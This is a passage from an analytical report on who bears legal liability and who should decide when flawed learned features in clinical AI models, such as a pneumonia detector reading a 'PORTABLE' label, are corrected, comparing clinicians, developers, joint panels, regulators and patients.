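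In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it alone first and then again with the AI's result. Nearly 75% of those given the first version said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those given the second. If the two groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

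These results are a guide to first impressions but not to verdicts, because reading a short story is very different from sitting through a trial with witnesses and opposing lawyers. They still support an easy precaution for anyone who has to work with a disputed model, which is to read the image and record the finding before looking at the score.

### The hospital edits the model itself

A hospital that retrains the model takes on much of the developer's legal risk. In the United States, a patient could sue the hospital for altering or testing the model carelessly. If the hospital had ignored its duties as a remanufacturer, the patient could use that as evidence against it. Mello and Guha describe a somewhat similar case, *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*. Someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, the patient received a lethal dose of morphine, and the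 lawsuit named physicians, a technician and the clinic.

The original developer would argue that the hospital caused the problem. The trial court accepted an argument like this in the Cerner case because the hospital had chosen the 10:00 default. Yeary (2020), writing on a blog about defending drug and device companies, approved of that decision. The appeals court disagreed because the misleading display was Cerner's own work. But it noted that under Virginia law, a patient must show that the danger existed when the product left the manufacturer's hands. A fault introduced only by the hospital's edit would not meet that test.

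An expert could separate the two causes by running the patient's X-ray through both the original and edited models. If the original model flags pneumonia and the edited model does not, the edit is the likely cause. If both miss the pneumonia but flag it when the expert adds a token to the image, the edit did not remove the original flaw. In that case, the patient might have a claim against both the developer and the hospital.

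Under the European directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into use becomes liable as its manufacturer. Device safety law defines what counts as substantial. If it sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A hospital could argue that removing the token only made the model safer, but this would be difficult if the edit had also made some correct predictions wrong.

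A hospital can defend itself by proving that the injury came from a part of the product it did not change. This defense might work if the hospital had only added a separate filter to the software. The proof is much harder after retraining, which can change weights throughout the network.

Europe exempts devices that a hospital makes for its own patients from certification, but probably not from liability. The EU's product liability directive counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. It applies only to commercial activity, but its introduction says that this can include products for publicly funded services, so a public hospital may be liable too.

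The same rules discourage developers from cooperating. A modification that the manufacturer authorises counts as within the manufacturer's control, so a developer that approves a hospital's edit may remain liable for the result. It can protect itself by testing the edited model and releasing it as an official version, or by refusing permission.

### The hospital declines the correction

More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model almost three years after the second came out. If a developer corrects a dangerous flaw and a hospital keeps the old version, an injured patient will probably sue the hospital.

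In the Georgia Court of Appeals case *Henley J. Ambrose v. Saint Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta, Inc* (2014), a surgical microscope had burned a patient's back during spinal surgery. The patient alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software that controlled the microscope's lamps. A lower court dismissed the case because he had not filed a statement from a medical expert, which Georgia requires for malpractice claims. The appeals court reinstated the case, ruling that he was alleging ordinary negligence, which requires no such statement. It did not decide whether the hospital was at fault.

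A hospital that forgot to install a correction would be in a similar position. If a committee of doctors had studied the new version and rejected it, the hospital could argue that the rejection was a professional decision and that the patient must meet the requirements for malpractice. Georgia's courts distinguish malpractice from ordinary negligence. ECRI's *Ambulatory Surgery* (2018) reports that the state's supreme court overturned a $22 million verdict in 2018 because the jury had treated a surgeon's failure to respond to device readings as ordinary negligence.

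A hospital can have a good reason to decline a correction, such as a local test in which it broke more predictions than it fixed. Lack of time to install it is a weaker reason, particularly if the hospital did not switch off the old version or warn its staff. The patient would also have to show that the new version would have raised an alarm in time. This could be difficult with the Epic model, because a locally trained version's scores depend on the hospital's own data.

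The developer would still face risk. In the Cerner case, the court held that the duty to warn covered the surgeon who used the software as well as the hospital that bought it. A notice to the IT department about "performance improvements" might not be enough if the correction was meant to stop the model missing pneumonia.

Under European law, manufacturers can be liable for failing to supply updates that a product needs to stay safe, although the directive does not create a separate duty to provide them. They are not liable if they supplied the update and the owner chose not to install it. But the pneumonia model relied on the token from the day it went on sale, so the patient could base the claim on that original defect. A third party's failure to act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, so the developer might have to pay in full and then try to recover some of the money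 from the hospital under national law.

### Whether liability discourages corrections

Developers have some reason to fear that a correction will be used against them. It draws attention to the old flaw, and the tests behind it may become evidence. It can also create victims who are more visible than those harmed by delay. A patient whose condition the new model misses can point out that the old model would have flagged it, while a patient harmed because the company delayed the correction may never find out.

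The law reduces some of these risks. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops a patient from using a safety improvement made after the injury to prove negligence or a defect. A court can still admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the developer denies it. The rule does not cover improvements made before the injury, so it would not help the developer if a patient were harmed later at a hospital that still had the old version. Under the European directive, releasing a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective. Courts may consider a recall, but it does not create a presumption of a defect.

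A developer that knows about a dangerous feature is usually safer legally if it corrects the feature than if it leaves it alone, because each new injury adds to the evidence that the developer ignored a warning. The incentive to look for unknown dangerous features is weaker, at least in the United States, because a company that never tests for them has no embarrassing results to disclose. Ignorance offers less protection in Europe, where a company can be liable for a flaw it could have discovered.

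There is little direct evidence of how developers and hospitals respond to these incentives. In the Cerner case, the dissenting judge warned that lawsuits like it could discourage products that improve care. Mello told Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care* that general warnings about AI liability could lead hospitals to make overly conservative decisions. Both are opinions about new technology in general, and neither is based on a count of delayed or abandoned corrections.

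Contracts can make the risk more predictable. Mello and Guha suggest that developers agree to pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals for errors in how they install or use it. The contract would also need to specify who pays if the hospital edits the model or declines an update. This can divide the cost between the developer and the hospital, but under the European directive it cannot limit what a manufacturer owes an injured patient.

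Some scholars want to change the law. Cestonaro, Delicati and colleagues (2023), in *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, reviewed 23 articles and found no agreement on who should be liable. One proposal would make doctors, manufacturers and hospitals jointly liable without proof of fault. Patients would not have to work out who made the mistake, but a doctor could have to pay for harm caused by a feature that only the developer could remove. Another proposal would assign liability to whoever could have prevented the accident, usually the developer. A third would compensate patients from a fund, as the United States does for some vaccine injuries. Developers might then find it easier to admit flaws, but they would have less reason to avoid them unless their payments into the fund depended on their safety record.

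### Records that would let a court trace a correction

In all five situations, who answers for the harm depends on which version scored the patient and what people knew at the time. Hospitals may not have this information. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, reviewed 23 studies and found weak plans for monitoring changes in performance. Several gave no details on updating or maintaining the model. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, warn that liability frameworks remain immature for models that vendors update silently.

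The table shows what a useful record of a correction could contain, with invented entries for the pneumonia model.

| Record | Example | What it would help a court decide |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version 3.1, alarm threshold 45, in use from 09:00 on 4 May | Which model scored the patient |
| Reason for the change | Erasing the token lowered scores by 12 points on average | What the developer knew, and when |
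| Requests and replies | Radiologist's report of 2 February; developer's answer of 20 February | Whether anyone investigated |
| Test results | 150 predictions fixed and 60 broken among 10,000 patients, with results for each group | Whether it was reasonable to release the new version |
| Approval | Names of the people who approved it, and the FDA clearance or the reason none was needed | Who took responsibility |
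| Notice to hospitals | Safety warning of 20 April; one hospital declined on 10 May after a local test | Whether a hospital had a good reason to refuse |
| The patient's case | Original X-ray, score, time, and the radiologist's reading before seeing the score | Whether the correction affected this patient |

Good records can also be used against the people who keep them, since a court may order that the records be disclosed. But in Europe, if the law requires a product to log its operation and it cannot do so, a court will presume that the product was defective.

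These records need to last for years. Under the European directive, patients have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product.

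The developer should also keep a working copy of every version it has released. Without the old model, nobody can run the patient's X-ray through it again to check whether the token, or its removal, changed the result.

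## Arguments for giving the veto to clinicians, developers, joint panels or regulators

Liability law can determine who pays after a correction goes wrong, but not who should have made the decision. Medical associations and nurses' unions have published positions on who should control clinical AI, and lawmakers have turned some of them into bills. Most of these positions and bills concern overriding a model's outputs, so applying them to a veto over its learned features requires some inference.

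### A label that also marks sicker patients

Suppose a radiologist reports that an FDA-cleared pneumonia detector uses the word "PORTABLE", which mobile X-ray machines print in the corner of their images. Staff take these machines to patients too ill to travel, so the label is more common on images of sicker patients. Unlike the metal token, the label carries real information about the patient, and it may do so at many hospitals.

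The developer builds a version that ignores the label and runs both versions on 1,000 X-rays from the radiologist's hospital. These results are invented.

| Patients | Current model | Model without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside, pneumonia (90) | 84 caught | 76 caught |
| Bedside, no pneumonia (210) | 105 false alarms | 50 false alarms |
| X-ray room, pneumonia (35) | 21 caught | 28 caught |
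| X-ray room, no pneumonia (665) | 33 false alarms | 67 false alarms |

The current model catches 105 cases in all, with 138 false alarms, and the corrected model catches 104, with 117 false alarms. But the corrected model misses eight more patients at the bedside and finds seven more in the X-ray room. Staff already watch bedside patients closely, while a patient missed in the X-ray room may go home untreated. Whether to remove the label therefore depends partly on how much each kind of error matters.

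### Clinicians

The American Medical Association argues that clinical experts are best placed to judge whether an AI tool is valid and appropriate. Under its policy *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, which its delegates adopted in November 2024, medical specialty societies, clinical experts and informaticists should set the standards for AI in their own fields. The Italian Society of Internal Medicine holds that the final clinical judgement must stay with the physician, and it wants clinicians to help design and validate AI tools (Balsano, Cabitza and colleagues, 2025, in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*).

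Clinicians know the disease and see what happens to the patients. The radiologist knows why staff use the mobile machine and can check whether patients who were imaged at the bedside and received high scores turned out to have pneumonia.

Clinicians also carry the duty of care. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) advises against using tools that "shift liability to clinicians without giving them meaningful control" unless formal evidence and governance support doing so. On this view, clinicians should have some power over a model if they answer for its results.

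Clinicians' organisations mostly ask for the power to override AI. National Nurses United, a US union, wants nurses to be free to do so without risking discipline, and wants unions to bargain over new technology before an employer selects it. In a survey by the union, 40% of nurses in hospitals that use an algorithm to predict patient outcomes said they could not override its prediction, according to Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*. The union was campaigning on the issue, so the figure may not hold for nurses in general.

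The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Markey and Blumenthal, would stop employers from punishing health professionals for appropriately overriding an AI model's outputs. It would not give them a veto over the model's learned features. Employers would also have to review feedback about outputs that staff often override, so the hospital would have to consider the radiologist's report, but nobody would have to correct the model.

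One of the U.S. Senate bill's protections could even make the model harder to correct. If radiologists kept overriding the model on portable images, that pattern would be useful evidence for the developer. But the bill would generally bar employers from sharing override data that could identify a particular professional, so a hospital with only two night radiologists might have to withhold its data. The bill would still let the hospital review how the model itself performs.

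A similar bill in California, AB 2575, passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. A spokesman for the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that the bill would shield clinicians from remedial action if their overrides harmed patients. Assembly member Ortega, who wrote the bill, replied that clinicians would still have to follow the standard of care. In a letter opposing the bill, the California Hospital Association (2026) and its allies said health care providers use AI only to assist them, not to make care decisions. If so, a right to override should change little in hospitals, though the nurses' survey suggests some hospitals do not allow overrides.

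Abdelqader and colleagues come closer to asking for a feature veto. They urge clinicians to demand a documented process for disabling or modifying each tool.

The main objection to a clinicians' veto is that each clinician sees only one site. At a small hospital that uses a mobile machine for everyone, the label does not indicate how sick a patient is. If the model behaved there as it does in the example, it would raise a false alarm for half of all patients without pneumonia, and a radiologist at a large hospital would have no reason to notice.

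Local vetoes could also split one product into many versions. If each hospital could keep or remove three disputed features, there could be eight versions of the model, and with ten features there could be 1,024. Each version would need separate testing. In the United States, a hospital that edited a cleared model would also risk taking on a manufacturer's duties.

Supporters can reply that a specialty society could make one judgement for every hospital, as the kidney specialists did. This would keep the judgement with medical experts and prevent hospitals from reaching different ones, but a society has no access to the network and cannot make a developer act.

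Another weakness of the duty-of-care argument is that lawmakers could correct the mismatch between liability and control by shifting liability away from clinicians, without giving them a veto. The AMA wants liability to fall on whoever best knows a system's risks and can best prevent harm. For a feature hidden inside a network, that will often be the developer.

### Developers

Developers already have most of the power to correct a model and the best means of investigating the label. A developer with data from 50 hospitals can check whether the label means the same thing at each one, then send every hospital the same tested correction.

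Some clinicians want this technical check. Shi, Yao and colleagues interviewed five physicians and four engineers before building a tool for correcting image models (*MEDebiaser*, 2025). One physician worried about making mistakes without realising it and preferred to double-check a model's performance with engineers. An engineer recalled a model that had picked up incorrect information because physicians had used it improperly.

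The strongest objection to giving developers the veto is that they have a commercial interest in not finding faults. Confirming a fault that a radiologist reported could mean a new FDA submission, a recall or lost sales. The AMA's policy states that voluntary agreements and voluntary compliance are not enough to keep patients safe. Developers could answer that they risk paying damages if they ignore a known fault, but Abdelqader and colleagues observe that vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, which weakens the argument that developers should have control because they bear the risk.

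A developer could reach a convenient answer without being dishonest. It could truthfully tell the radiologist that the model finds one fewer case per 1,000 X-rays with the label removed, and end the report there. That total would hide the seven extra patients the model finds among those X-rayed in the X-ray room.

The developer may also misunderstand local practice. For example, a hospital might use mobile machines for even mildly ill patients in isolation, to avoid spreading infection. The label would mean something different there, and the developer might not learn this from the images alone.

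### Physicians and engineers together

Shi and colleagues built MEDebiaser to let physicians correct a model directly while engineers check that it still works. They were not trying to remove hospital markers. Their targets were rare conditions, which models learn poorly because they see few examples, and conditions that often occur together, which models confuse. The tool works in rounds:

1. A model trains on labeled images, and the software shows physicians its heat maps.
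2. The software ranks the images by how likely they are to need correction. Physicians can choose to rank by the model's confidence, by how concentrated the heat map is, or by how often the condition occurs with others.
3. Where the heat map looks wrong, a physician draws an outline around the area the model should use.
4. Fine-tuning penalises wrong predictions and also any difference between the heat map and the outline.
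5. Physicians look at the new heat maps and the number of correct predictions. Engineers can also see technical measures such as AUROC.

For use in hospitals, Shi and colleagues say engineers must test each physician-tuned model on held-back data before anyone promotes it for wider use.

The team first tested the method on about 11,000 chest X-rays from the NIH collection, keeping a tenth for the final test. Physicians outlined the relevant areas in up to 100 images. Most comparisons focused on thickening of the lining around the lungs (pleural thickening), which is rare in the data.

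| Extra training | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 12.9% | 30.6% |
| 100 selected images, no outlines | 0.613 | 14.0% | 32.0% |
| 50 selected images, outlined | 0.620 | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| 100 selected images, outlined | 0.675 | 16.0% | 37.5% |
| 100 random images, outlined | 0.631 | 14.1% | 32.3% |

The physicians' outlines raised AUROC by 0.062 in a comparison of the same 100 images with and without them. The corrected model was still poor, since five in six of its alarms were wrong and it missed most cases. The physicians also chose their images from a pool that included test images, and Shi and colleagues do not say whether they removed those images before the final test. If they did not, the result is too favorable.

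In a second study, six ear, nose and throat specialists each worked with an engineer on 3,084 images of the ear. The physicians made the corrections, and the pairs could talk only while evaluating the results. Each physician spent 6 to 19 minutes on the corrections over three to five rounds, not counting the model's training time.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the physicians rated the tool 5.67 on average for reducing the problem with rare conditions, while the engineers rated it 4.83. Several physicians said the heat maps now matched the right areas better, but two engineers noted that the performance measures had hardly changed. With six people in each group, the difference in ratings could be due to chance. It still illustrates why a joint review needs both professions, because a heat map can look better without the model becoming much more accurate. The pairs did not repeat the task in their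 usual way, so the study cannot show that the tool made them faster or more accurate than ordinary collaboration.

MEDebiaser could help stop a model from relying on the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of an image, since outlining the lungs would direct the model away from that corner. It would be less useful if the model also recognised portable images by their blur or the patient's posture, which change how the lungs look as well.

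Other proposals share the oversight of AI more widely. The AMA told a Senate committee that physicians should be full partners from design to clinical use, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*. An AMA toolkit advises health systems to set up processes for governance, accountability and oversight, according to Becker's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems*. The Right to Override Act would require employers that use clinical AI to set up a committee made up of at least half non-managers and including representatives of any union. The committee could suggest improvements, but the employer would only have to review them.

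Panels can be slow. The Senate bill would require its committee to meet only once a quarter, so the radiologist's report could wait three months. If the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a month, over those three months the current model would miss 21 more patients X-rayed in the X-ray room than the corrected model would, and 24 fewer X-rayed at the bedside. The specialists in the ear study took minutes, which suggests that a small standing team could examine a report quickly, though agreeing on what to do might take longer.

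A panel can also blur who is responsible. Abdelqader and colleagues say that responsibility for an AI error already spreads across the vendor, the hospital and the clinician. Each panel member could say that the others had approved the change. Naming one person to sign the decision would reduce this problem, but the panel would still need a rule for disagreements. Shi and colleagues do not specify who prevails if the physician likes the new heat map and the engineer sees no improvement.

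### Regulators

National Nurses United wants a regulatory agency to test and approve all new health technology before sale and to monitor it afterwards. Developers and hospitals that use the technology would have to show that it is safe. The AMA also wants binding national rules, with closer scrutiny of AI that could do more harm. Neither organisation proposes that an agency decide on individual features, but their reasons could also support that.

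A regulator doesn't profit from the model and isn't tied to one hospital's habits. It could also require every manufacturer to test for a flaw found in one product, whereas a developer can correct only its own model. If one pneumonia detector relies on the portable label, for example, others trained on similar images may too.

However, regulators rarely examine how models work internally. The FDA had authorised 882 AI devices by May 2024, according to the AMA, and inspecting the learned features of each one would be a huge task. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an analysis finding that most of the AI devices it examined had reached the market on the basis of retrospective studies at a single site. In a study like that, the pneumonia detector could have scored well by reading the label. Regulators also act late, since they may not hear about a fault until someone reports it, and waiting for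 their approval can then delay the correction.

A regulator could detect the problem without inspecting the network's internals by requiring the manufacturer to report results separately for portable machines, used at the bedside, and fixed machines, used in the X-ray room. This works only for groups that somebody has thought to ask about, so the regulator would still depend on reports like the radiologist's.

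The AMA wants the AI tools that health insurers use to review claims to be audited at least once a year and after any material change to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines, according to Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The proposal covers only those tools, but a similar rule for diagnostic models would require an audit after a feature veto, because a veto changes the model.

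### Whether an AI system may decide or only propose

In June 2026, AMA delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. They also directed the association to seek laws requiring autonomous tools to work under the treating physician's direction, as Henry reports. These policies cover patient care, but the same concern about oversight applies to an AI system that edits a diagnostic model. Not everyone accepts the limit, even in patient care. Utah is running a pilot of autonomous prescribing.

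The main arguments for letting AI decide are speed and scale. An AI system could search thousands of features, find one that detects the "portable" label on X-rays, and build and test a corrected model long before a quarterly committee's next meeting. But nobody has yet shown how reliably AI judges features that are less obvious than chest drains.

Another objection is that nobody would be answerable for the AI's mistakes. California has partly addressed this by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Assembly analysis of AB 2575. A company that let AI remove features on its own could not use that defense, so it has a reason to keep a person checking the results.

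Even a very capable AI system would need weights for the different errors in the portable-label case. Removing the label means that eight more patients are missed at the bedside and seven fewer in the X-ray room. If every missed patient counts equally, removal is slightly worse. If missing a patient in the X-ray room counts double, because that patient may go home, removal is better, since it prevents 14 points of harm and adds eight. False alarms would also need a weight. The AI could do this calculation by itself, but whoever chose the weights would have made much of the decision.

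### What patients could decide

National Nurses United wants hospitals to get patients' informed consent before using AI to diagnose or treat them, and wants patients to have a right to a second opinion. The AMA asks for less than informed consent, which it says can bring paperwork and delay care. Its ethics code obliges physicians to tell patients about tools that influence their care, and its AI policy would let a patient ask a licensed clinician for an additional review.

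Refusing AI or getting a second opinion doesn't give patients power over a learned feature. Like an output override, either choice affects only one person's care. A patient is also unlikely to know that the model reads the portable label, and some bedside patients will be too ill to make a choice about AI.

Patients could have more influence as a group. The kidney task force heard from patients before it chose an equation, and the AMA wants developers to disclose how they involved the populations their tools affect. But the committee in the Right to Override Act would not have to include a patient.

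Patients have a strong claim to be heard on which errors are worse. Someone whose pneumonia a hospital missed can describe being sent home untreated, and a former intensive care patient can speak about the risk of a late diagnosis at the bedside. Neither needs to understand the network. But a few volunteers cannot represent every patient, and the two groups may want opposite outcomes. Patients would also depend on the developer or hospital for the figures, so someone independent would need to check that the comparison was fair.
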